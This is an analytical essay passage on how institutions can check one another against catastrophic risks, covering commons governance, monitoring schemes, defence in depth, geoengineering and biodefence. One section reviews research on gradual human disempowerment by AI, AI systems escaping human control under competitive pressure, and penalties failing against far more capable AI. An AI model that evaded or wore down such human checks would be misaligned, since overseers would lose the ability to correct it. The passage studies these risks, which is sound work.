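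Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who would accept an international inspectorate that could search someone's freezer for anthrax if evidence pointed there. The inspectors would also need access to military laboratories, sometimes based on evidence from a hostile state. Governments with the most to hide would be the least willing to let them in. Caplan thinks that Wright considers only the best case and that an agency with real power over one global problem could slowly grow into a world government.

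Bostrom's "structured transparency" would instead limit what the people running a surveillance system can do. Several independent parties would each have to approve the system before it could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with names and faces removed where possible. A government would have to give these parties a veto over its own security services and leave them free to use it, and someone would have to oversee the parties themselves.

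## The view that institutions can be built to check one another

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. If every overseer needs another overseer, the chain never ends, and no institution can be trustworthy until another already is. People who hold the fifth view think the chain can end even if none of the institutions in it is free of bad motives. They think people can arrange institutions so that each one in the chain is easier to watch than the one before, and each overseer has something to lose by doing its job badly.

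### The second-order problem

Suppose a hundred fishers share a bay and catch too much. They would all gain from a limit on the catch and an inspector to enforce it. But a fisher who refuses to pay the inspector's wage still benefits from the healthier bay, so each would prefer that the others pay. This is the *second-order problem* of getting people to create and maintain the institution that would solve their first cooperation problem.

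In 1988 the political scientist Robert Bates objected to theories that explain institutions by their benefits. The benefits explain why people want an institution, but not why anyone supplies it. The political economist Ostrom (1990) started from this objection in *Governing the commons*. Her second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, quotes Bates's complaint that a new institution is "subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve". Even people who agree that they need a rule may quarrel over which one, since each prefers the version that favours them.

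Ostrom split the difficulty into three puzzles. The first is *supply*, or who will take the trouble to design the rules. The second is *commitment*. An irrigator can promise in spring to take water only on his turn, but in a drought one stolen day of water may save his whole crop, and his neighbours know this when he makes the promise. The third is *monitoring*. Catching and punishing a cheat takes time and loses the punisher goodwill, while everyone shares the benefit. The group could reward its punishers, but then somebody has to provide the rewards, which the philosopher Jon Elster called a third-order free-rider problem. The puzzles also make one another worse, because if nobody monitors, nobody can believe the promises, and then there is no reason to draft rules.

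One familiar solution is to put somebody in charge. The owner of a firm keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, and a ruler keeps what is left of the taxes, so both have reason to make rules and enforce them. A world authority would be the largest case. Ostrom points out that competitors push a firm's owner towards efficient rules, while a ruler has only rebellion and military defeat to fear. This solution also leaves out the groups that have managed without a ruler, whose success Ostrom wanted to explain.

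### A race to pump water

One of her cases is the groundwater beneath greater Los Angeles. Layers of gravel and sand hold the water, and rain slowly replenishes it. If people pump water out faster than rain replaces it for long enough, the gravel compacts and can never again hold as much, and seawater gets in near the coast.

California law made the race to pump worse. A water company could establish a right by pumping continuously for years, and a landowner above the basin could lose his right if he waited too long to object. If he sued before the court recognised a shortage, he paid for a lawsuit and got nothing. Attorneys told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

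Since 1913, users in the Raymond Basin, an inland area of 40 square miles, had been pumping more groundwater than nature replaced. The city of Pasadena pumped as much as all the other producers together, so it had the most to lose. For about ten years it caught floodwater and spread it over gravel beds, where it seeped into the basin for everyone's use. By the 1930s the city no longer wanted to pay for the others. After failing to get them to agree to joint cuts, it sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers in 1937.

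The court first asked a state agency to find out how much water there was. The study cost about $53,000 and took until 1943. The agency found that users pumped 29,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), though the basin could replace only 21,900, so they had to cut back by about a quarter.

All the parties now had the same figures, and they knew that if they didn't settle, a judge would decide who lost. Ostrom illustrates the bargaining with a simplified example in which landowners above the basin pump 12,000 acre-feet, the other producers pump 18,000, and they must cut their combined pumping to 22,000. If the judge gave the other producers priority, the landowners would be left with 4,000. If he gave the landowners priority, the others would be left with 10,000. Equal percentage cuts would leave the landowners with 8,800 and the others with 13,200. Neither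 side could count on doing better than that in court, and a full trial would be slow and very expensive.

Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to make equal percentage cuts. One attorney represented half of them, which helped. One of the holdouts signed later, and the judge's ruling of December 1944 also limited pumping by the other, which never signed. The judge appointed the state agency as "watermaster" to measure what everyone took, and let producers hurt by the cuts obtain water rights from others.

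Water users could tackle the problem one step at a time. Sharing the cost of a study was much easier than giving up water, and the study made it possible to bargain. The settlement turned disputed claims into fixed rights, so a producer who left water in the ground no longer lost it to a neighbour. By the 1960s, users had ended the race to pump in the coastal basins as well. Special districts there taxed pumping, brought in river water and injected fresh water along the shore to keep seawater out. The producers of 1937 would probably not have agreed to all these steps at once.

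But they built on existing institutions. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, a study of a neighbouring basin, stress that the producers designed most of the measures themselves but needed public institutions to carry them out. A court could order a study, charge everyone for it and bind a company that refused to sign. Rival nuclear states have no such court above them, so the case is better evidence that institutions can grow than that they can start where none exist.

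### Why a few guards are easier to watch

Ostrom's cases show that people sometimes solve the second-order problem. A mathematical model in *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how.

They illustrate it with the communal forests of rural Japan, where households took firewood, thatch and fodder. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026), a later essay on the model, explains that each household had its own zone, which changed every year, and could harvest only on certain days. In a large forest nobody could see a neighbour breaking these rules, so villages hired "detectives" who patrolled on horseback and could demand cash and sake from offenders.

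Detectives could take bribes. But villagers had only a few detectives to watch, instead of dozens of households, and everyone knew who the detectives were and what they were supposed to do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where the lead author works, a detective with a bad reputation could lose his job and his social standing.

In the model, a person meets a series of strangers. A stranger may trust him, and he then either keeps faith, at some cost, or cheats. The next stranger sometimes learns what he did and decides whether to trust him. Keeping faith therefore means paying now for trust later, and people differ in how much they care about later. The model calls this patience and gives it a value between 0 and 1. In the case most favourable to cooperation, a person keeps faith if his patience is at least

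cost of keeping faith ÷ (chance of being seen × expected value of being trusted next time)

Suppose keeping faith means giving up 0.5, others see it a quarter of the time, and the expected value of future trust is 1. The patience required to keep faith is then 0.5 ÷ (0.25 × 1), or 2. Nobody's patience exceeds 1, so everyone cheats.

Now add an institution. People sometimes get the chance to contribute to it, and strangers trust those who do. Contributing costs a third as much as keeping faith, and others see it three times as often. The institution turns each unit it receives into three units of incentives, half as fines for cheats and half as extra monitoring. If nine people in ten would contribute, the numbers become:

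| Choice | Cost | Chance of being seen | Patience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep faith, with no institution | 0.50 | 25% | 2.00 |
| Contribute to the institution | 0.17 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Keep faith, with the institution | 0.28 | 70% | 0.44 |

People's concern for their reputations is as weak as before, but it is enough to make them contribute to a system of monitoring and fines, which makes honesty worthwhile in the harder case. Lie-Panis and colleagues compare this to lifting a heavy load with a pulley.

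The chain holds if contributing requires little and is visible enough for reputation alone to sustain it, and the institution produces strong enough incentives for the original task. An institution that turned each unit into only a third of a unit, for example, would reduce the required patience from 2 to about 1.6, which is still impossible. Enough people must also be patient, or there will be too few contributions. Finally, contributing must be evidence of trustworthiness. If most contributors would still cheat, strangers have no reason to trust them, and the reward for contributing disappears.

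This fits some evidence about real institutions. In 1970 Italy gave its new regional governments the same powers and procedures. Some northern regions, such as Emilia-Romagna, governed far better than southern ones such as Calabria, and the best predictor of how well a region governed was how many people took part in groups like choirs and sports clubs. Lie-Panis and colleagues also cite a comparison of 23 societies in which institutions were better where people behaved more honestly without any incentive. Such comparisons can't easily show which came first, since good institutions may also make people more honest.

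A more serious limit is that the people in the model can only contribute or hold back. This describes a lazy detective well enough, but not one who uses his powers to extort money from honest villagers, a problem the paper leaves to future research. The more power an institution needs to control a danger, the more this omission matters.

Lie-Panis extends the idea to longer chains. Mechanics maintain aircraft, supervisors check the mechanics, safety departments check the supervisors, national authorities audit the airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. Each level has fewer people than the one below, and they are easier to see. The officials, however, answer to voters, who are again a large group and have little reason to study aircraft maintenance, but don't have to because a crash makes the news.

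Reputation also requires people to agree about who has behaved well. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) models a public body that supplies shared verdicts, and finds that it can greatly increase cooperation. People may still choose their judges badly. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models players who vote for the monitors who watch them. Stern monitors, who penalise anyone who helps a person of bad reputation, defeat mild ones, even though the mild monitors would have achieved more cooperation with less surveillance.

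Some groups can enforce their rules without special guards. In the Turkish fishery of Alanya, which Ostrom (1990) describes in *Reflections on the Commons*, about 100 fishers draw lots each September for named sites and then move along by one site each day. Anyone who takes a good site out of turn will meet the fisher assigned to it, who has a strong reason to object. Monitoring takes almost no extra effort, because the fisher who would lose the site is already there to notice. Arms control can use the same self-interest, since each side badly wants to know whether the other is cheating.

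### Forming an institution in the laboratory

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006) tested whether people will set up an institution when they could leave the work to others. Subjects played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, they chose how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefited everyone.

Suppose each of the four players has 20 tokens, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Each ends with 20 if all keep their tokens, and with 32 if all contribute everything. But a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one he contributes, so he does best by keeping his own, whatever the others do.

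Before contributing, players could form an organisation. Each player first said whether he was willing to join. The willing players then voted, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. Members shared its cost, and any member who held money back paid a fine. Outsiders paid no fine and still received their share of the pot.

With the numbers above, and ignoring the organisation's cost, three members would end with 24 tokens each and the outsider with 44. The three would resent this, but they would still be better off than with 20. Two members would end with only 16 each, which is too little to make joining worthwhile. Standard theory therefore predicts an organisation of exactly three, as it did for one version of the experiment. In the other version, contributions were worth more and the predicted size was two.

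Subjects formed organisations more often as the rounds went on, and by the final rounds between 70% and 100% of groups had one. Groups that could form an organisation contributed more, and more steadily, than control groups that could not, and they ended up richer despite the cost.

But about three-quarters of the organisations included all four players, which the theory did not predict. When all four were willing to join, they formed the organisation 69% of the time in one version and 91% in the other. When one or two stayed out, the rates fell below 23% and 38%. Players often preferred no organisation to one that let somebody else free-ride, even when they would have gained from the organisation.

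This is encouraging about the second-order problem, but it also suggests that a holdout may keep everyone else from acting. In the earlier example of ten states with dangerous weapons programmes, nine might refuse to stop because the tenth won't, even though nine stopping would remove most of the danger. Kosfeld and colleagues make a similar comparison with the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty from which the United States withdrew. In the Raymond Basin, the 31 signatories could go ahead because the court also bound the one company that held out.

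The experiment also leaves out the problem of keeping enforcers honest. Its fines were automatic and always the right amount, so nobody could bribe the enforcer. The paper explicitly sets this problem aside.

### Guarding the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up that question in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He had helped found mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. Designers usually assume that people take only actions the rules allow. Hurwicz pointed out that people can also break the rules, for example by bribing the referee. Rules therefore work only if someone deters violations, and whoever does so can break the rules too.

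Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could still end. If some people at some level will enforce the rules because they believe in them, they can keep the guards below them honest, and those guards can do the same for the next level down. This can work even if most people in the chain are selfish. But the honest few need enough power, and a corrupt organisation has strong reasons to keep it from them.

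Lie-Panis gives an example from American history that supports Hurwicz on this. James Madison designed the Constitution so that rival branches of government would restrain one another, on the principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Congress later relied on a similar kind of check when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. But in the election of 1800, a technicality gave the Federalists a chance to block Thomas Jefferson's victory, and state governors prepared their militias. The system survived because President John Adams left office peacefully when his allies might have fought.

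The economist David Rahman's 2012 paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* proposes a way to motivate monitors that relies less on virtue. The employer secretly asks a worker to misbehave now and then, and rewards the monitor for catching it.

Suppose a safety inspector spends $100 worth of effort on each visit to a laboratory. Real faults are so rare that she could stay at home and report that all was well for years. Her employer therefore has the laboratory leave a harmless fault in place on one visit in twenty, chosen at random, and pays her for finding it. If the reward is more than $2,000, looking earns her more than $100 per visit on average. She can't tell which visits are tests, so she has to look every time, and she will then also find faults that nobody planted. (The employer must check the faults she reports, or she could claim the reward by reporting one on every visit.)

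Rahman ends the regress by testing the inspector on days when the employer already knows the right answer, so no second inspector is needed to check the first. The scheme fails if the laboratory warns the inspector about the tests, or if the employer does not want the truth. A company that would rather not know about its faults can skip the tests or plant only faults that are easy to find, so the conflict of interest reappears with the employer. The scheme is more useful to someone who would bear the loss from a missed fault, such as an insurer or the government of the country where the laboratory is.

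### What changes when the harm is catastrophic

Most of these arrangements rely on people dealing with one another repeatedly, on others being able to see what they do, and on everyone surviving any mistakes. A catastrophic risk can undermine any of these conditions, though not always to the same degree.

Repeated dealings are the easiest condition to meet in ordinary times. Inspectors return to the same laboratories, and governments with nuclear arsenals negotiate with one another for decades. But Ostrom warns that people stop caring about a resource's future when others may destroy it whatever they do. In the leverage model, a chance of catastrophe in each round has the same effect as reduced patience, and moderate dangers leave the incentive to cooperate almost intact. Someone with a patience of 0.5 who expects a 1% risk per round behaves as if her patience were 0.495, which is still above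 the 0.44 she needs to cooperate. At a 20% risk per round, it would be 0.4, and she would cheat.

Reputation fails as a check when a single move could end the dealings. A state that could disarm its enemy with a first strike would not need that enemy's trust afterwards. The same goes for a company or state that expects a new technology to put it permanently ahead of everyone else. Future trust is then worth almost nothing to it, however patient it is. Reputation can therefore support routine inspection of a dangerous technology for many years and still fail when one party could win outright.

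How easily outsiders can observe an institution's conduct depends on the danger. A large nuclear plant is hard to hide, whereas a small laboratory working on pathogens may look like any other. Safety records are also much less informative than they are in aviation. Suppose careless operators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and careful ones a 1 in 10,000 chance. After a century, about 90% of the careless operators would have a clean record, compared with 99% of the careful ones, so a voter or minister could hardly tell them apart by their records.

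Inspectors would therefore have to watch how people work, which requires access to the workplace. That is one reason for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. Secret tests are most useful here because they give inspectors something to find when real disasters are too rare to show who is paying attention. So this assumption fails for small or hidden activities, and for any system that judges people by their accident record, but it can hold for large facilities that admit inspectors.

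The assumption that people survive their mistakes fails for the catastrophe itself. The Alanya fishers needed more than ten years of trial and error to find their rules. In the Raymond Basin, 31 years passed between the start of the overuse and the ruling that ended it. Blomquist and Ostrom consider such delays normal, and expect users to start asking questions only after they see harm, such as a well turning salty. At the earlier illustrative hazard rate of 0.5% a year, a 31-year delay would mean a 14% chance of catastrophe before the institution began to work.

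Some ways of enforcing an agreement also become too dangerous to use. Blomquist and Ostrom discuss a model of a fishery in which every fisher restrains himself because the others will overfish forever if anyone cheats once. The threat works because carrying it out would ruin them all. If states enforced an agreement on dangerous weapons this way, one violation, or one false report of a violation, would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop. They would need milder penalties, which may not deter a state with much to gain from cheating.

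People can recover part of what they lose here by practising on mistakes they survive. A government can plant a harmless fault to find out whether its inspectors are lazy or corrupt, and it can change the inspection rules several times before anything terrible happens. Rivals can begin with a limited project, such as a jointly funded study, as the water producers did. This kind of practice can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to imagine a fault before planting it.

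## Whether a remedy fails together with the danger

The five views disagree on two factual questions: whether remedies tend to fail along with the danger or add to it, and whether the people who produce a danger act against it in time. Beck and Luhmann would expect a remedy to share the faults of the society that made the danger. Jablonowski wants to remove the danger so that nobody has to rely on safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count on protective technology still working when people need it, and a world authority would make protection depend almost entirely on one institution. Institutions that check one another help only if they don't all fail at the same time.

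### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a danger must get through before it can kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. If terrorists release an engineered virus, prevention has failed, but health officials may still contain the outbreak. Even if they can't, the virus may never reach remote communities or crews at sea.

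If each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of one event that defeats all three, such as a war that destroys the security services, the hospitals and the food stores, the total rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is 51 times as high. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats several safeguards that people had counted as separate.

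An auditor who examined the layers one at a time would miss most of the risk. She would find that each fails 14.5% of the time and multiply the three figures to get 0.3%. That calculation wrongly treats a layer's average failure rate as its failure rate in a disaster. In this example, response fails 41% of the time once prevention has failed, and resilience fails 86% of the time once both have failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula is correct because it uses conditional probabilities like these, but records of how hospitals cope in ordinary years don't provide them.

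The common cause also changes which improvements help most. Halving one layer's ordinary failure rate, from 10% to 5%, lowers the overall failure rate only from 5.10% to 5.05%, while halving the chance of the common event lowers it to 2.6%. Adding a fourth layer that the same event also defeats barely helps, but adding one that the event does not affect, and that fails 10% of the time, lowers the overall rate to 0.5%.

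Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they leave interactions between layers of defence out of their analysis, but they give examples. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two airliners, followed a terrorist attack on a different airport. Planes diverted by the attack had crowded the airfield where the collision happened, so pilots couldn't use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn planners not to keep the instructions for a power cut on computers.

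The exposure reading of the self-referential problem is a claim about this kind of failure, with the danger itself as the common cause. How far it holds depends on the danger. A nuclear war could destroy the ministries and emergency services that were supposed to prevent it or limit it, but people live all over the planet and some have several years' worth of stored food. A virus doesn't go looking for them either. A human attacker or a hostile AI might, because an opponent who wants nobody to survive can study the survival plans beforehand. Exposure is therefore most serious for dangers that can aim at the defences. (It is also a reason to be careful about using one AI to check another, if the two may share a fault.)

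Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that the people who create a risk often have the most power to prevent it. This is less true of the other two layers of defence, response and resilience. A town can store grain for a decade of poor harvests without permission from a nuclear state, so the circularity in the original argument is strongest for prevention. Storing grain is still much worse than avoiding war, since most people would not live to eat it.

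### When the cooling stops

Stratospheric geoengineering would need a continuous supply of particles, which another disaster could interrupt. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines how this might happen. It cites computer simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2°C per decade once the supply stops, ten times the rate of warming when the paper was written.

A functioning society would have strong reason to keep the supply going, so Baum and colleagues think the main danger is a collapse that leaves nobody able to do it. The same collapse would destroy much of what people need to survive sudden warming, such as climate forecasts for farmers and the means to ship food from regions with good harvests to regions with bad ones. They can't rule out that this double catastrophe would cause extinction, but they think survivors might adapt and rebuild.

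If one country or one rich individual ran the cooling programme against everyone else's wishes, a local crisis or a change of mind could end it. But the rest of the world would still be functioning, and could restart the cooling and then phase it out slowly. If a broad coalition ran the programme, and many members could carry on alone, only a far larger disaster could stop it. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, since both left major industrial countries intact. Extra operators therefore make a stoppage much less likely, but any that still happened would come during a global catastrophe, when the world was least able to cope with it. A dependable programme can also run for longer, which lets more greenhouse gas accumulate while it runs.

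Researchers disagree about how serious such a shock would be and how well people could manage it, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a study of the costs and benefits of reflecting sunlight. The particles fall out over several years, so survivors who still had suitable aircraft would have some time to resume releasing them. In a nuclear war, ash from burning cities would cool the planet abruptly, and temperatures would then rise fast as both the ash and the particles cleared.

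### If institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a much slower common cause. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over this work, the people in charge have less reason to consider what everyone else wants, and this can happen without any AI seizing power.

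Competition would drive the process, because a firm that replaces its staff with faster and cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so its rivals follow. Wages would then shrink, and the state would draw more of its revenue from AI profits. In *Position*, the version for a 2025 machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state funded this way has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

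This is a common-cause argument in which the common cause is a trend rather than an event. People who object to what a company does can normally strike as workers, boycott as customers or demand a law as voters. All three checks depend on somebody needing people's labour, money or consent, so they are less separate than they look. A strike achieves nothing if the employer was about to dismiss the strikers anyway, and a boycott by people with no income doesn't reduce the company's sales.

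*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the result permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of regaining it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, and officials might keep their formal authority.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether those powers will still have any effect.

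*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, contains a better reply. People who lose their wages can still own shares, and AI could invest the income for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Human owners would also still be the main customers for films, news and everything else AIs produced, and people who saw others ruined by addictive products would have reason to avoid those products.

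But few people own much capital, so the likely result on this account is extreme concentration of power among humans. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could still protect themselves. If researchers had made AI reliably truthful and helpful, these leaders would get good warnings, and they are few enough to agree on limits. The notes put the chance of *everyone* losing power in such a world at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

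That criticism seems fair against the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is much less reassuring about remedies. For most people, the checks would still have failed together, and any repair would depend on a small group that had gained from the change. The obstacle to repair would then be that group's conflict of interest, rather than the remedy's exposure to the same danger.

It is also unclear whose instructions a government's AI would follow. *Also very rough response*, a counter-reply on LessWrong, says that if the systems serve the state itself, human officials will approve decisions that none of them made. If they serve a particular leader, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the existing state and its citizens would fight.

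Defenders of the argument doubt that even the powerful could stay in charge without losing to competitors. Suppose two companies have equally capable AI. One tells its AI to win, and the other tells its AI to win while keeping its human managers in control. The second company is at a disadvantage, so the first may beat it and end up with no human in charge. But the size of the disadvantage depends on what "control" requires. Managers who approved every decision would slow the company down, whereas owners who only set the goals and can replace the AI might lose very little.

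Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible because people interpret what is happening to them and act on it. He gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might organise against it well before it could. But he thinks major social conflict may accompany the spread of AI, and that the expectation of very advanced systems could itself disrupt societies. The resistance that protects people's influence might therefore be dangerous too.

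Much of the disagreement is about when to act. The Alignment Forum notes recommend leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has started, and people could then use AI to help solve it. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that waiting weakens the ability to respond, because each visible crisis takes analysts and money away from prevention, and officials who let an AI decide lose practice at making decisions themselves. By the time people gain a right to contest an AI's decisions, few are still able to use it.

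In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years with the standard ones. These figures come from equations he chose, not from observation, so they aren't a forecast. He concludes that the safeguards only delay the outcome. Yet ten or fifteen extra years could matter a great deal if people used them to build protections that don't erode in the same way. He proposes several of this kind, including prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change, decisions that humans must deliberate on themselves, and barriers that stop money in one part of society from buying influence in another. He accepts that these measures would be inefficient.

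In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) give another reason why time may be short. They argue that inconsistent values and flawed forms of government have lasted because human affairs move slowly enough to leave a margin for error, and that AI would remove this margin by speeding everything up. If so, legislatures could be too slow to respond even to changes that economists consider gradual.

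Penalties may not keep a check working when people are much weaker than the systems they are checking. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), institutions can protect a weak party by making the strong one lose from conflict, but only while the loss stays large relative to what the strong party can produce. A $1 million penalty deters somebody who would gain $500,000 by breaking the rules, but not once the gain reaches $10 million. Some scholars have proposed legal rights for AIs to give them a reason to keep trading with humans. These have the same limit, since they help only while trade is worth more to an AI than breaking the agreement. Control over chips and data centres may preserve more leverage, because an AI needs them to run, but everyone else would then depend on whoever controls the chips, and that controller would also need to be checked.

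No economy has stopped needing human labour, so nobody can test the argument directly. The nearest comparison may be states funded by oil, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and are often less responsive to them. Norway is a well-known exception, and it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This is only one country, but its example is some reason to build the checks while governments still need people.

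### When the remedy adds danger

A remedy can survive the danger and still make things worse. Suppose a danger has a hazard rate of h, a remedy removes a share e of it, and the remedy brings a new hazard rate of r. The remedy lowers the total only if

r < e × h

Since e can't be more than 1, r has to be smaller than the original danger, and usually much smaller, so a remedy for a rare catastrophe must be extremely safe.

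Baum and colleagues reach a version of this condition for geoengineering. They compare the chance that civilisation is permanently destroyed if the programme goes ahead, mainly through a double catastrophe, with the chance that climate change permanently destroys it if the programme does not. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* frames the question as how likely another catastrophe is, whether the cooling could continue through it, and how well people could then endure rapid warming.

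As an invented example, suppose climate change alone has a 0.02% chance each year of ending civilisation, and cooling would remove three-quarters of that risk. The benefit, e × h, is then 0.015% a year. Suppose also that a collapse large enough to stop the programme has a 0.1% chance each year, and that the sudden warming would raise the survivors' chance of never recovering by 10 percentage points. Then r is 0.01% a year, which is less than the benefit, so the programme helps. If the increase were 20 points, r would be 0.02% and the programme would do harm.

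The answer can also change after the programme has begun. Baum and colleagues note that a stoppage becomes more damaging as greenhouse gases accumulate, so decades after a government sensibly decided to start, r may overtake e × h. Cutting emissions and helping communities become self-sufficient in the meantime would hold r down. Tang and Kemp (2024) generalise from the same case in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, arguing that researchers should study the harms a technological fix could cause as rigorously as the problem it is meant to fix. For a world authority, r would include the chance of a lasting tyranny.

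Adding more safeguards of the same kind can also raise r. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 paper by the political scientist Scott Sagan, makes this point about guards at nuclear sites. Extra guards make an outside attack harder, but one of them may be working for thieves. Guards may also pay less attention because they assume a colleague is watching, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

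Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help thieves. A site with ten guards then has a 1% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 50 has a 4.9% chance. Suppose also that the 40 extra guards cut the chance of a successful attack from outside from 2% to 1%. If any disloyal guard could arrange a theft, the extra guards would add 3.9 percentage points of insider risk, and the site would be less safe overall. If only one disloyal guard in ten could manage it, they would add about 0.4 points, and the site would be safer. A rule that nobody enters the vault alone might reduce risk more than the extra guards do, because it makes each insider less dangerous.

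### Biodefence as a source of risk

The American anthrax attacks may be a real case of an insider turning a defence into a danger. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and that he had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

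In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's charge, but that the science alone could not establish their source. The FBI had also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory. If the FBI was right, a programme to protect people from anthrax supplied both the spores and the skill to use them. Even if it named the wrong man, a laboratory is still a likely source, because the letters contained a strain that researchers commonly used. The attack killed five people, far short of a global catastrophe, and anthrax hardly spreads from person to person.

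The danger is greater with pathogens that do spread between people. In 2011, two research groups reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in influenza research. Supporters said such work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics answered that an accident or theft could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent, and that safer research could provide most of the benefit.

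American policy has changed repeatedly. The government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017, subject to a special review. In 2024 it announced broader rules, due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous research of this type in certain foreign countries, to suspend it at home until a new policy was ready, and to revise or replace the 2024 rules within 120 days. A suspension lowers r immediately, but whatever protection the research would have provided is lost.

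Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a severe natural pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year, and that the disputed research would lower that chance by a fiftieth more than safer research could. The benefit is 0.02 percentage points a year, so the research reduces the overall risk only if escapes from all the laboratories together cause a comparable pandemic less than once every 5,000 years on average. If ten laboratories do the work, each must keep its risk below one in 50,000 a year. No laboratory has existed long enough to demonstrate this from its record. If the research prevented a fifth of natural pandemics, the limit would be ten times looser. Supporters and critics can therefore agree about how often accidents happen and still disagree about the policy, because they expect different benefits.

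This is an argument against particular research, not against biodefence as a whole. Better ventilation, stocks of good masks and routine wastewater testing don't require making a pathogen more dangerous, so their r is close to zero. They would also help against an outbreak whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate.

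## Whether institutions have reduced dangers of their own making

Institutions have dealt with lesser dangers of their own making several times, though usually late and seldom completely. We would not expect this if nothing could start to reduce a catastrophic risk.

| Danger | Who produced it | Who acted | What prompted them | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents, Japan | Power companies, under a regulator inside the ministry that promoted them | Parliament | The Fukushima accident | 11 years (2001–2012) | Political pressure to restart and extend plants |
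| Offshore oil accidents, US | Oil companies, under an agency that also sold them leases | The Interior Department | The Deepwater Horizon blowout | 29 years (1982–2011) | Safety rules that change with the government |
| Reactor accidents, US | The nuclear industry and the Atomic Energy Commission | Congress | Critics and an energy crisis | 20 years (1954–1974) | Government laboratories that regulate themselves |
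| Ozone loss | Makers and users of CFCs | Governments, later with the makers' support | A scientific warning, then measurements | 13 years (1974–1987) | Decades of recovery |
| Biological weapons | The US military | President Nixon | Low military value and public hostility | 26 years (1943–1969) | A secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear arsenals | Mainly the US and the Soviet Union | Their leaders | Cost and better relations | 41 years (1945–1986) | About 12,000 warheads |

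The times run from the start of the dangerous programme or faulty arrangement to the main reform, except that the ozone figure starts from the first warning and the arsenals figure ends when warhead numbers peaked.

### Reform after an accident

Japan's former nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

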